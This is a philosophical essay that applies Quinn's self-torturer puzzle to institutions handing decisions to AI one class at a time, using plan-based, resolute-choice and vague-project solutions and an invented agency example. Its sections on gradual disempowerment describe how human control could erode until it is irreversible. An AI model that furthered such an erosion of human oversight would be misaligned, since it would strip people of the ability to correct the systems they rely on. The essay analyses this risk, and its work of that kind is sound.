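# Rational plans, vague projects and arbitrary bright lines for capping delegation to AI

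## What is the self-torturer puzzle, and how does delegation to AI resemble it?

Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) presents a thought experiment about rational choice. A man earns a large sum each time he accepts an increase in an electric current running through his body. Each increase is too small for him to feel, so he seems right to accept each one. If he accepts them all, he ends up rich but in agony, and wishes he had never begun. Philosophers still disagree about what he does wrong and what would have entitled him to stop.

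Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) may face a similar choice. A ministry, a hospital or a software firm can hand its decisions to AI systems one kind at a time. Each handover may save money and make no noticeable difference, yet a long series of them may leave the organisation in a position that none of its members would have chosen. One common proposal is to set a limit, so that some decisions stay with people however capable AI systems become. But any such limit could have been set slightly higher or lower, so somebody can always ask what makes this particular step the wrong one. Quinn's puzzle raises the same question in a simpler setting.

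### Quinn's case

The details of the puzzle rule out several easy answers. Doctors fit a man with a portable device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings differ so little that he cannot tell them apart by feel. Each week begins with a free trial in which he may compare all the settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He then either stays put or moves up one setting and collects $10,000, but he may never go back down.

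If he always moves up, he reaches setting 1,000 after about nineteen years. He then has $10 million and enough pain that he would return all the money to have the device switched off. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, adds that this is believable even if the pain is never especially intense, since it will continue without a break for the rest of his life.

The free trial lets the self-torturer sample even setting 1,000 before he takes the first step, so he does not go wrong through ignorance of how the settings feel. His preferences get him into trouble even though they are the same in the last week as in the first. He differs in this way from a woman described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a survey of problems that arise when choices are spread over time. She sincerely plans to save for retirement but, as each chance to save comes near,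 prefers one more small indulgence.

The self-torturer's predicament also arises in ordinary life. Quinn compared it to eating. One more bite gives pleasure and will not make anyone look fatter, but very many bites will. White passes a doughnut shop on his way to the train and observes that no single doughnut would make a real difference to his weight, his health or his bank balance. That remains true however many he has already eaten.

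### Preferences that run in a circle

A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another. Preferences are *transitive* if someone who prefers x to y, and y to z, also prefers x to z. *Orthodox theory* here means the standard theory of rational choice, on which a rational person's preferences form a consistent ranking and he takes the best available option at each choice. In *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, Budolfson (2024) notes that the theory implies that a rational person's preferences never run in a circle.

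The self-torturer's do. Take any setting n. At n + 1 he feels no worse and has another $10,000, so he prefers n + 1 to n. He therefore prefers setting 1 to setting 0, and setting 2 to setting 1. If his preferences were transitive, he would also prefer 2 to 0. He prefers 3 to 2 as well, so he would prefer 3 to 0, and the same reasoning, repeated often enough, would have him prefer 1,000 to 0. But he does not prefer 1,000 to 0. He would far rather have no money and no pain. With "<" for "is less preferred than", his preferences look like this:

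0 < 1 < 2 < … < 999 < 1,000 < 0

These preferences are *cyclic*, meaning that he prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers the first to the last. No setting is his favourite, because he always prefers the next one up or, at 1,000, setting 0. He therefore can't follow the advice to take the best option when he considers the whole dial. If he applies it each week to the two options in front of him, he ends at 1,000.

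Defenders of orthodox theory have long argued against such preferences with the "money pump" argument, which Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. In the encyclopedia's version, Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for any swap he favours. He starts with computer C and $100. Someone offers him B for C, then A for B, then C for A. He accepts each time and ends up with computer C again and $97. The self-torturer's situation is stranger because he receives every payment.

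His preferences are hard to dismiss because each link in the circle looks reasonable by itself. The same encyclopedia entry shows how easily a circle forms with only three options. Jay can take a fascinating job with low pay, a fairly interesting one with decent pay, or a dull one with very good pay. He prefers the fascinating job to the fairly interesting one, and the fairly interesting one to the dull one, because each time the difference in pay is too small to matter to him. But he prefers the dull job to the fascinating one, because the difference in pay between those two is large enough to count.

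The orthodox reply is that one of the self-torturer's preferences for the next setting must be mistaken. Defending the orthodox theory, Budolfson argues that at some setting the extra money is worth less than the extra pain, even if the man cannot tell which setting it is. How well this reply works depends on whether the case has a best stopping point.

### Two questions

Everyone agrees that the self-torturer should, roughly, turn the dial up at least a few times, make a good deal of money, and stop before the pain gets bad. Explaining why this is rational is difficult, and White splits the problem into two parts.

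*Why stop at all?* Going all the way to 1,000 is plainly a mistake, although every step towards it looked right. An answer must explain what the mistake is.

Suppose the self-torturer has reached setting 300, an acceptable place to end up. Setting 301 feels the same and pays another $10,000. To solve the puzzle, we have to explain how it can be rational for him to turn that down.

A solution can answer one question and leave the other open. We can know that the man at 1,000 went wrong somewhere without knowing which step he should have refused. If a man stops at 300 because he planned to, his plan may explain why he stopped, but it does not explain what goes wrong when somebody who never made a plan ends up at 1,000. Much of the disagreement among philosophers comes from solutions that answer one question well and the other badly.

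White also sets a condition that any answer has to meet. If the man could choose only once, between living at setting 300 with the money that goes with it and living at setting 301 with $10,000 more, taking the higher setting would seem fine. The same goes for any other neighbouring pair of settings on the dial. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, in a 2012 article that White discusses, use the term *non-segmentation* for the idea that a step may be right when it is offered once, even though taking every such step in a known series is irrational. So an answer has to explain why it matters that the man faces a series and knows where it leads. In White's view, anyone who says that 301 is a bad choice even as a single offer has denied that there is a puzzle to solve.

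### Delegation in small steps

No author appears to have linked Quinn's puzzle to AI by name, so the comparison that follows is this report's own. Several writers on AI describe the same pattern without discussing the philosophy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, comes closest. It describes people losing control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or cuts costs. Managers hand over one task, find that they now need AI to keep up with the faster pace, and hand over another, without anyone setting out to surrender authority.

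This worry is usually called *gradual disempowerment*, after the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. Earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI mostly imagined a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that incremental improvements in AI could be enough to undermine human influence over the economy, culture and the state. It argues that these systems have served people partly because they could not run without human participation. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, that dependence weakens, and so do explicit means of control such as voting and consumer choice. Competition gives each organisation a reason to cede more control to AI, and Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible.

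Set beside Quinn's case, the parts correspond as follows.

| Quinn's case | Delegation to AI |
|---|---|
| The setting on the dial | How many kinds of decision AI systems make |
| $10,000 for each step | Time saved or costs reduced, visible almost at once |
| Pain, with no felt difference between neighbouring settings | People's declining ability to understand, correct or overrule what happens, with little change at any one step |
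| No going back | Dependence on the new arrangement, which makes withdrawal costly or impossible |

The comparison depends mostly on the third row. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about armed forces, where human control may shrink by amounts too subtle for anyone to detect until people have already ceded their authority.

Such steps could add up in software development, for example. A firm's engineers might decide many times a day whether to let an AI system write a particular function. Each decision to delegate is small and saves a little time. After a few years, the system might be writing three quarters of the firm's new code, although nobody chose that total.

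That total is a share of code, not of decisions, since an engineer who reads and accepts what a system has written keeps at least a formal say. In the puzzle's terms, it shows the position of the dial but not the amount of pain, so the firm might have lost very little that matters to it.

### Where the likeness is weak

The self-torturer is one man who gets the money, feels the pain, and loses nothing he already has by stopping. Delegation often involves many parties, and those who collect the savings may not be those who bear the loss. Stopping can also be expensive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, firms replace human managers because holding back would put them at an immediate economic disadvantage. Such a firm might see clearly where the series leads and still lose more by stopping alone than by continuing. It then needs to coordinate with its rivals, and an account of what a single rational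 agent should do will not solve that problem. Groups can still face Quinn's problem when someone decides on their behalf. Budolfson points out that the case has the same structure as a textbook exercise in pollution control, except that the exercise concerns the good of society rather than of one person. But the regulator in that exercise sets one limit for everybody. The comparison with AI therefore fits best where a single institution receives most of the gains, suffers most of the losses, and is free to choose.

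Quinn also stipulates that the man can never return to a lower setting. Without that condition the puzzle would be much easier, because he could go up until it hurt and then come down a little. Organisations can usually take a decision back, though with some difficulty. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that extensive delegation could gradually reduce human agency. They call the result permanent disempowerment only if no realistic means of restoring that agency remain, and they note that people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that control exists at different levels, so losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. An office may, for example, stop deciding individual cases but still choose who or what decides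 them.

An organization that can take work back from AI now may not always be able to. If the clerks who used to do the work retire and nobody trains successors, taking it back gets harder every year. Delegation can be more or less irreversible, and the more irreversible it is, the more force the puzzle has.

AI systems also change. Setting 300 feels the same to the self-torturer in the tenth week as in the nine-hundredth, and he can check. But the system that handles an agency's licence renewals this year may be replaced next year by one that makes fewer mistakes, or one whose mistakes are harder to spot, so the gain and the loss from the same handover both change. The self-torturer also gets a trial, whereas the agency cannot let AI make eighty kinds of decision for a week and then go back to three as if nothing had happened. Budolfson doubts that even the self-torturer learns enough from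 his trial, because sampling a pain does not show him what it would be like to live with it, or with the money. Finally, the next offer may never come. Quinn could stipulate a thousand offers, but a forecaster has to argue for them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that technological progress continues without interruption.

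The last difference, which may matter more than the others, is that the self-torturer's harm is a feeling, while an organisation's loss of control is not. If he cannot feel any difference between settings 300 and 301, 301 is arguably no worse for him. An organisation can lose control without anyone noticing, though better measurement might detect the loss. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that methods like time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies could reveal disempowerment before its worse effects arrive. Where such methods work, it is sensible to use them, and much of the puzzle goes away. The puzzle remains where the losses are too slow or too diffuse for anyone to attribute to a single step.

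### An agency with a hundred kinds of decision

An invented numerical example can be used to check the proposed answers. A public agency makes 100 classes of decision and can hand them to AI systems one class at a time. Each handover brings 1 unit of benefit, but it also does harm, and the total loss after n classes is n²/50 units, so the harm starts small and grows faster. One possible reason is that each handover leaves fewer people who understand how the agency's work fits together, so later handovers do more damage. The agency does not notice losses across fewer than nine classes. Its actual net benefit after n classes is n − n²/50 units.

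| Classes handed over | Total benefit | Total loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | −100 |

When the agency considers delegating one more class, it sees a gain of 1 and no loss, so every step looks like an improvement. The loss is in fact 0.02 units at the first step and 3.98 at the hundredth, but the two steps look the same to the agency. It can easily compare no delegation with complete delegation, and it prefers none. Its preferences are therefore circular, like the self-torturer's. It prefers delegating 1 class over 0, 2 over 1, and so on up to 100 over 99, but it also prefers 0 over 100. The example stipulates that the agency suffers a definite loss at every step, whether it notices or not, which Quinn left open. This makes the case easier for orthodox theory to handle, because anyone who knew the formula,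 which the agency does not, could calculate where the net result is highest.

If the agency wants to hold back, it can set its limit as a bright line or as a standard. A *bright line* is a rule whose breach anyone can see without weighing the merits of the case, such as "AI systems decide at most twenty classes". A *standard*, such as "appropriate human oversight", requires judgement in each case. Officials who apply a standard one step at a time may find themselves back in the self-torturer's position, because the twenty-first class will seem about as appropriate as the twentieth. A bright line spares them that judgement, but it has *arbitrary placement*, which in this report means that a limit of nineteen or twenty-one would have been as reasonable and the agency could not have noticed the difference.

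A *reserved domain* is a class of decisions that only a human may make, however capable AI systems are. The agency might reserve every decision to close down a business. The boundary of the class can be sharp or blurred, depending on how the drafters describe it. A *human in the loop* requirement means that a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. It doesn't limit the number of classes in which AI systems may be used, so the agency could use them in all hundred and still comply, provided that a person approved every result.

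## Does a plan made in advance give a reason to stop?

The most common answer to the puzzle, the *plan solution*, is that the self-torturer should choose a stopping point before he starts and then keep to it. White explains that this is appealing because the considerations for and against moving up are otherwise the same every week, and they always seem to favour the higher setting. A plan adds his intention to stop at the setting he chose, which counts against going on once he reaches it.

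A defender of the plan solution has to explain how the man should choose his stopping point and why he should stick to it when he gets there. White thinks the second is the real difficulty. It may be hard to say exactly where the man should plan to stop, but 1,000 would obviously be a bad plan. If he planned to stop at 300 but would rather have 301 when he gets there, it is much less obvious why his earlier intention should matter. People normally drop a plan once they see that something else would serve them better.

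### Choosing the point

Erik Carlson, in a 1996 article that White discusses, tried to settle only where the man should plan to stop. Carlson's rule is that he should plan to stop at the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one. If the rule also required him to prefer it to every higher setting, no setting would qualify. The rule is attractive because a man who follows it will never wish he had stopped at a lower setting.

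To apply the rule to the agency with a hundred classes of decision, suppose it compares handing over n classes with handing over nine fewer, since it notices no loss across fewer than nine. Its total loss after n classes is n²/50 units, so the extra nine classes bring 9 units of benefit and add (n² − (n − 9)²)/50 units of loss, which simplifies to (18n − 81)/50. The added loss stays below 9 as long as n is 29 or less. Comparisons with even fewer classes favour n more strongly, because the earlier handovers did less damage, so only the nine-class comparison needs checking.

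| Comparison | Extra benefit | Extra loss | The agency prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 classes with 20 | 9 | 8.82 | 29 |
| 30 classes with 21 | 9 | 9.18 | 21 |
| 30 classes with 29 | 1 | 1.18, unnoticed | 30 |
| 29 classes with 21 | 8 | 8, unnoticed | 29 |

Carlson's rule therefore gives 29. The preferences in the table also form a small circle: the agency prefers 29 to 21, 21 to 30, and 30 to 29. The rule breaks the circle by excluding 30, because the agency prefers a lower position to it, and keeping 29, because the agency prefers only a higher position to it. But the answer depends on both how large the agency's losses are and how well it can perceive them. If it noticed losses across five classes rather than nine, the same rule would give 27.

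The formula settles each of the agency's comparisons, but the self-torturer's preferences are less definite. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, quotes Quinn's remark that no experiment could determine the first setting that the self-torturer likes less than setting 0, or even the first at which his preferences become unclear. If Quinn is right, Carlson's rule may not pick out any setting.

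One remedy is to plan with a coarser, "filtered" series. The man considers only settings far enough apart for him to have clear preferences between them, perhaps every hundredth one. A popular summary of Quinn's article points out that the man's evaluations seem to be transitive only on a large scale. If he prefers 0 to 500, and 500 to 1,000, he will also prefer 0 to 1,000. But if he prefers 51 to 4, and 103 to 51, it does not follow that he prefers 103 to 4. In a coarse enough series, he can therefore choose his favourite setting.

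Filtering works for the agency too, but the result varies with the filter. If the agency considers only every ninth position, its favourite is 27. With every twelfth position it is 24, and with every fifteenth it is 30. Carlson's rule excludes 30 because the agency prefers 21 to it, but 21 is not in the series that goes up by fifteens. The agency has clear preferences within each series, but they don't determine which series it should use.

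Duncan MacIntosh proposes making an explicitly arbitrary choice. According to Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, he would have the man find "a vaguely bounded safe region" and pick a setting inside it at random, by tossing a coin or using a random number generator. The agency could likewise pick at random from the numbers 20 to 30, each of which leaves it with a net result of at least 12 units.

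MacIntosh has also argued, more radically, that a man whose preferences really are intransitive should go all the way to the maximum, because wherever he stays there is another position that he prefers (quoted in Andreou, *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, 2015). Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that this ignores the man's view of the series as a whole. If he could choose any one setting from the entire dial, he would never choose the last.

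All these methods assume that the man can tell roughly which settings are acceptable before he has lived with any of them. Budolfson doubts that the free trial can teach him this, and concludes that "make a plan and stick to it" isn't very useful advice. His objection is weaker when the plan aims for a wide safe range than when it aims for a single best setting, because a planner can be badly wrong about where the middle of a wide range is and still choose a setting inside it.

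### Why keep to it?

Now suppose that the man has chosen 300 and reached it. According to orthodox theory, he should take the best option available, and he prefers stopping at 301 to stopping at 300. Portmore stresses that Quinn gives the man complete self-control, so he can move up one setting and stop there if he decides to. On the orthodox view, he would therefore be wrong to stop at 300, whatever he had planned. Anyone who thinks the plan gives him a reason to stop at 300 has to reject or amend that view.

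Quinn rejected it. White quotes his principle that "a reasonable strategy that correctly anticipated all facts (including facts about preferences) still binds". The man may change his plan if new information comes to light, but not simply because he would now prefer to. His wish to go on isn't new information, because when he made the plan he knew that he would reach 300, feel no difference between 300 and 301, and want the extra $10,000. But if a doctor told him at setting 200 that the current was damaging his heart, the plan would no longer bind him.

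This principle gives the answer most people want, but Quinn still has to explain why a plan should bind someone because it was based on a correct forecast. A man who correctly predicts that he will want a second cup of coffee tomorrow, and decides today not to have one, still seems free to change his mind. A defender of Quinn could say that the coffee drinker loses nothing by giving in, whereas the self-torturer needs some way to avoid ending at 1,000. The argument then depends on the consequences of abandoning a plan.

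Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice* offers a more general defence. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice* (2007), explains it with a woman who ranks three outcomes: A first, then B, then C. She can take B now, or wait and choose later between A and C. But her preferences are unstable, and if she waits, she will choose C over A. What she should do depends on how she plans:

- A *myopic* planner sets out for A, changes her mind along the way, and ends up with C, her worst outcome.
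- A *sophisticated* planner foresees that she would choose C, so she settles for B at once.
- A *resolute* planner waits and then takes A, because that was her plan.

Resolute choice gets her the outcome she ranked first. To make it possible, McClennen gives up *separability*, the requirement that continuing with a plan is acceptable only if the same course would be acceptable as a new plan for someone starting from that point. Under separability, the self-torturer would treat each week's offer as though he had just arrived at his present setting with no history, whereas the resolute planner takes her history into account.

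Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a case that makes giving up separability look reasonable. An amnesiac self-torturer faces the same offers but forgets each one. He thinks his pain comes from an accidental injury, and he has no reason to expect further offers. If he accepts every time, he ends in agony, yet he doesn't seem irrational. The ordinary self-torturer does seem irrational, although he faces the same pairs of settings, so his knowledge of the series must make a difference.

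McClennen defends resolute choice on the ground that the resolute planner does better by her own lights than the other planners do. Verbeek discusses David Velleman's objection to such arguments. Velleman argues that if we choose a method of choosing because it works well, we are already using some method to make that choice, and the question was which method is correct. Verbeek agrees that success alone can't show that a method is rational. He concludes that each of the three ways of planning can be rational in the right circumstances.

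Even if success were the right test, it would not be enough to support the plan solution. In the self-torturer's case, resolute choice clearly wins if A is stopping at 300, B is staying at 0, and C is going to 1,000. But he can also stop at 301, which he prefers to 300. If resoluteness is rational because it leads to preferred outcomes, that justification cannot explain why he should refuse a small departure from his plan that leads to an outcome he prefers.

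### The predicted slide

Michael Bratman tries to fill this gap with a test based on regret. As Tenenbaum and Raffman summarise it, it is rational for someone to keep to a plan she would now prefer to revise if she reasonably judges that she will regret revising it and will not regret keeping to it. They apply the test to a woman who planned to stop at setting 25 and is tempted by 26. One extra setting by itself would give her nothing to regret. But Bratman thinks she can reasonably expect to go all the way to 1,000 once she passes 25. The original decision was her best chance of stopping, and if she does not keep to it, there is little reason to think she would keep to another.

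This is a plausible prediction about many people. Portmore gives the example of a smoker who always prefers quitting after one more cigarette to quitting now. If she has already broken several resolutions to quit, she has good reason to doubt that she will keep the next one.

Quinn's puzzle, however, concerns someone who is fully rational and has no trouble with willpower. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that the woman should stop at 25 if her only alternative is going to the end, but they see no reason to think that it is. She knows that the last setting is unacceptable, and if she is rational, she can expect to stop before it. Perhaps some people can stop only where they planned to, but that would be a fact about their psychology rather than about rational choice.

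Bratman's supporters could answer that the slide follows from the woman's own reasoning. If the case for 26 was good enough to override her plan at 25, she will have an equally good case for 27 once she reaches 26, and so on. Portmore shows that such reasoning easily leads to a contradiction. Suppose the self-torturer ought to advance whenever he can go up one setting and stop there, and would prefer to do so. If he always does what he ought to, he will advance every week. His first step will therefore lead to 1,000, which is a good reason not to take it, so he both ought and ought not to take the first step.

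Portmore argues that nobody can be required to do something he could do only by responding badly to his reasons, and that advancing is sometimes like this for the self-torturer. If Portmore is right, a rational man can stop without having made a plan, and Bratman can't assume that he will keep advancing without one.

The agency example shows how far an agent might slide if it followed its preferences but could predict its own later choices. Suppose the agency knows that there are exactly 100 classes and reasons backwards from the end. From 92 or above it would continue to 100, because it notices no loss over so short a distance. At 91 it would notice the loss and stop. At 90 it would go on only to 91, knowing that it would stop there. The same reasoning gives further stopping points at 82, 73, 64, 55, 46, 37 and 28. The pattern ends at 28 because the agency prefers 28 to everything lower.

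An agency that starts at 0 and reasons in this way will stop at 28. It would prefer 29, but it foresees that it would then carry on to 37, which is noticeably worse than 28. This supports Bratman's idea that a predicted slide can justify stopping, although the slide is only nine classes long. Yet the stopping point also depends on the total number of classes, which seems irrelevant. If the agency had 102 classes, the same calculation would stop it at 21. It is hard to believe that adding two classes at the far end of the series could make it rational to hand over seven fewer.

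### What is wrong with stopping at 26?

Suppose the woman decides at 25 that one more setting is worth it, and stops at 26. She has more money than she planned, and she cannot tell her pain apart from the pain she planned for. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is irrational about what she did. On a strict plan solution she made a mistake, because she changed her plan without any unforeseen reason. But the outcome is acceptable, and she prefers it to the one she planned.

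Tenenbaum and Raffman reject the objection that she was lucky and that, having ignored her plan once, she had no right to count on stopping at 26. She knew what each setting would bring and had full control over what she did. The same argument applies to MacIntosh's random pick. If a random number generator gives the woman setting n and she stops at n + 1 instead, she has still stopped within the safe region.

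They also doubt that people generally need a device to tell them when to stop. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web knows that one more second won't cause a missed deadline, though enough extra seconds will. Such a person doesn't usually decide in advance which second to stop at, but just stops in time to finish the memo. On their view, the woman needs to stop at an acceptable point, because a tolerable amount of pain is a *vague project*, a goal with no exact boundary and no single necessary step.

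White calls the question about 26 a good one but does not think it refutes the plan solution. Defenders of the solution have to answer it, and Quinn and Bratman have both offered explanations, but neither seems to cover this woman. Bratman's depends on a slide that never happened. Quinn's implies that she broke a binding plan, but he can't point to anything she lost by breaking it, since she is content with the result. The objection is compatible with a more modest view, on which a reasonable plan permits her to stop at 25 without forbidding her to stop at 26. That view would explain why someone who refuses a preferred option need not be irrational, but not why anyone must keep to a plan exactly.

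### The man who never planned

White's own objection is more serious because it concerns a case with no plan to keep. He imagines a man who intends only to stop at some point before the pain gets too bad. The man takes the money every week and eventually reaches setting 1,000, in terrible pain. He never intended to stop at any particular setting, so he has not abandoned an intention, and therefore hasn't broken Quinn's principle or failed Bratman's test. Yet he has made the same mistake as anyone else who goes to 1,000.

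Failing to make a plan cannot be what the man did wrong in going to 1,000. White changes the end of the story so that the man, again without a plan, trusts himself to stop in time and does. He may deserve some criticism for taking the risk, although White finds it hard to say what the criticism would be. But he has avoided whatever was wrong with going to 1,000, even though he also failed to plan.

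Despite this objection, White allows that making a plan may be good practical advice, since someone who chooses a stopping point and keeps to it will avoid the disaster. But advice about how to avoid a mistake need not explain what the mistake is. White instead proposes judging the man by the plan it would have been reasonable for him to adopt at the outset, whether or not he adopted it.

### Andreou on what rationality requires

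In a 2015 article, Chrisoula Andreou gives a different account of the mistake and argues that the puzzle is usually presented in a misleading way. Philosophers tend to emphasise that the self-torturer ends up with something he likes less than what he started with. But because his preferences run in a circle, he likes every option less than some other. At least for the sake of argument, Andreou accepts Quinn's controversial view that a rational person may end up with an option that serves his preferences worse than another he could have had. If that were never rational, the self-torturer could not rationally stop anywhere.

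This makes it harder to say what is wrong with finishing at 1,000. If the self-torturer may stop at 300 although he prefers 301, we have to explain why he may not finish at 1,000 although he prefers 0. We cannot say that he ranks 1,000 much lower, because circular preferences do not give him a ranking. Andreou also points out that the money pump argument does not help, since the self-torturer cannot buy back his starting point at any price.

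She answers that people appraise options individually, for example as terrible or fantastic, as well as comparing them in pairs. Budolfson sets out the principle from her book *Choosing Well* (2023) that a rational person does not choose from a lower category when a higher one is available, provided his ranking of the categories is not itself circular. The self-torturer can put the settings into categories even though he can't put them in order. If he ends at 1,000, his mistake is choosing something terrible when something fantastic was available. He makes this mistake whether or not he had a plan, so Andreou's account avoids White's objection.

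Neighbouring settings that feel the same can still belong to different categories. Raffman suggests, and Andreou finds it plausible, that a viewer may put two patches in different colour categories when she sees them separately but in the same category when she sees them side by side. Similarly, the man might find no difference between two neighbouring settings when he compares them and still judge them differently when he considers each alone.

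Andreou's principle explains why restraint can be rational. At some point the man has to settle for a setting that he likes less than the next one, or he will leave the best category. The principle also sensibly permits the woman who stops at 26 to choose either 25 or 26, if both are in the best category. A plan can help her stay within the category, but going on to the end is irrational because it leaves the category, not because it breaks the plan.

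The principle is less helpful near the edge of a category. The boundary may be vague, and a man who thinks he is still among the fantastic settings can tell himself that one more step will not take him out of them. Budolfson adds that the man may not be able to identify the good settings with confidence until he has passed most of them. A planned stopping point well inside the category would therefore be useful, even though Andreou's principle does not require him to stop exactly there.

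### A plan in the form of a cap

None of these philosophers discusses caps on the use of AI, so applying their arguments to one means extending them. Suppose the agency announces that it will hand over no more than 20 classes of decision. The announcement can serve as a plan in Quinn's sense if the agency foresaw the pressure to exceed the cap. It might have recorded that handing over a twenty-first class would save money and that nobody would notice any harm. When a manager later makes those two points, she tells the agency nothing new, so on Quinn's principle she gives it no reason to raise the cap.

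That argument is weaker if AI systems have become more reliable than expected, or if staff have forgotten more of the work. Quinn's principle allows the agency to reconsider in either case. Budolfson sees a possible advantage in Bratman's version of the plan solution, because someone who learns along the way that the pain is milder than he feared can update his plan without later regretting it. An agency that learns from each handover must likewise be able to lower or raise its cap.

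Bratman's prediction may also be more plausible for an agency than for Quinn's ideally rational man. Directors leave, and their successors may know that the agency made one exception without knowing why it meant to stop after that one. If the agency allowed the twenty-first class because one more would make no noticeable difference, rejecting the same argument for the twenty-second will be awkward. This claim needs evidence about how organisations actually behave, and an agency with a good record of stopping after small exceptions would have less reason to fear that one exception would lead to more.

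The question about stopping at 26 also applies to the agency. If the agency goes to 21 classes and stops there, its net result rises from 12 units to 12.18, so judged by results alone it has done nothing irrational. A defender of the cap would have to point to some other drawback, such as the agency becoming less able to refuse later requests, or complaints from people who relied on the announcement. Quinn's case has no counterpart to those complaints, because the self-torturer promised nobody anything.

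White's objection limits how far plans can support the case for caps. An agency that never announces a limit and drifts to 100 classes has gone wrong just as badly as one that announces a limit and ignores it. The plan solution can recommend a cap to both, but it can explain only the second agency's mistake. On Andreou's account, both have made the same mistake if they rank "our staff could still take this work back" above "nobody here could do it any more". Stopping at 20 classes would keep an agency in the better category, but if stopping at 23 would too, her principle gives it no reason to prefer 20.

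## Can a goal with no exact boundary justify stopping?

Andreou's principle permits the self-torturer to stop at certain settings, but does not single one out. Tenenbaum and Raffman think nothing more exact is available, because he wants a life relatively free of pain, and no particular setting marks the point where such a life ends. People pursue vague goals like this all the time, usually without disaster. Tenenbaum and Raffman therefore ask how anyone rationally pursues such a goal before returning to the dial.

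### Writing a book

Their main example is writing a book. It is vague how good the book has to be, and also how long it may take. They list five further facts about the project:

1. Finishing it takes many separate actions, such as typing a sentence.
2. Skipping any one of these actions would not have prevented the book.
3. On many occasions the writer would rather do something else, because working at that moment is so unlikely to matter.
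4. If she did something else on every such occasion, she would never write the book.
5. She would rather work on every possible occasion than not write the book at all.

Her preferences have the same structure as the self-torturer's. Suppose that one Sunday at four o'clock she puts down the newspaper and goes back to work, only because she wants to finish the book. After finishing it, she realises that reading one more article would have made no difference. Tenenbaum and Raffman think she is unlikely to regret going back to work and has no reason to.

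A goal can be vague without being a vague project, because a vague project also takes many actions over time. Baldness has no exact boundary, for example, but someone who wanted to give hair-growth products to all bald people could conceivably do it by pressing one button. A goal that can be reached in several ways is not necessarily a vague project either. A woman who wants to buy milk on her way home can stop at any of the seven shops she passes, but if she has passed six without buying any, she must stop at the seventh. The writer never reaches such a last chance, because there is no single moment at which failing to type would prevent her from finishing the book.

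### One requirement and many permissions

Tenenbaum and Raffman assess the writer from two perspectives. The *extended* perspective covers the whole time she spends on the project. Over that time, her only requirement is to take the means necessary to her end, which means working often enough to produce an acceptable book. Many different patterns of work would satisfy it. The *punctate*, or momentary, perspective covers what she can do at a given moment. At that moment, the project permits her to work but does not require it. She may work even if she would rather read and reading would do no harm.

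She needs these permissions to meet the requirement. If rationality required her to do whatever she preferred at each moment, considered by itself, she would keep reading and never finish the project. But a duty to work at a particular moment would be stricter than the project requires, since she could skip any one moment and still finish.

A permission of this kind applies when a project is *generally implicated* in a choice. This means that one of the agent's options is an action of a certain type, and that four conditions hold:

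- She will have several opportunities to perform actions of that type during the project.
- If she never performed one, the project would fail.
- No particular action of that type is necessary or sufficient for success, or could be known to be.
- She knows that the first three conditions hold.

Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that some situations cancel the permission. The writer may not go on typing while someone she loves is trapped in a burning building. And if an author is on her deathbed with a few pages written and no hope of finishing, the project doesn't give her permission to spend her last hours on it.

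Someone who always chooses the newspaper ends up without a book and has acted irrationally, even if none of her choices was irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman use the term *top-down irrationality* for a pattern of actions that is irrational although no action in it is. They believe most theorists tacitly assume this is impossible. Paul Weirich, whom they quote, states the assumption openly. He holds that rationality recommends swimming the English Channel only if starting, continuing at each moment and finishing are all the best thing to do at the time.

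The self-torturer has two vague projects, living relatively free of pain and making enough money. To succeed in the first, he must refuse an offer at some point, although no particular refusal is necessary. He is therefore permitted to refuse, but only at the later settings, because refusing at the start would make him fail in the second project. He is rational if he ends up with acceptable amounts of money and pain. If he goes to setting 1,000, he has failed, but no single step need have been his mistake.

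Quinn gave the man preferences and said nothing about projects, so this solution may seem to change the puzzle. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the puzzle depends on his preferences seeming reasonable, and that they seem so because we recognise in them a commitment to a fairly painless life, which most people would not give up for any sum. A critic would have to describe someone equally reasonable who has the same preferences but no such commitment, and Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that anyone can.

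### Barry's injection

Their theory also has to respect non-segmentation, so it must let the self-torturer accept any single offer made on its own. They illustrate this with Barry, who has ordinary preferences about money and pain and has developed a bad back. His back now hurts as much as the device would at a setting where the self-torturer ought to have stopped. Researchers studying vitamin A absorption offer him $100,000 for a single injection, which will make his back worse by an amount he cannot feel. Many more injections would leave him in agony, but the researchers want to give only one, and Barry can trust them.

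Barry may surely take the money, and Tenenbaum and Raffman think he is arguably required to. Orthodox theory has trouble supporting this conclusion because it has to treat Barry's choice like the self-torturer's at an equal level of pain. If it requires the self-torturer to stop there, it must also require Barry to refuse $100,000 to avoid a difference he will never feel.

On the vague-project theory, Barry's case differs because he does not face a series of experiments. The first condition for general implication therefore fails, and his project of living without much pain does not permit him to refuse. If scientists were running similar experiments all over his university, he would face a series and could reasonably turn the first one down.

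### An agency with two projects

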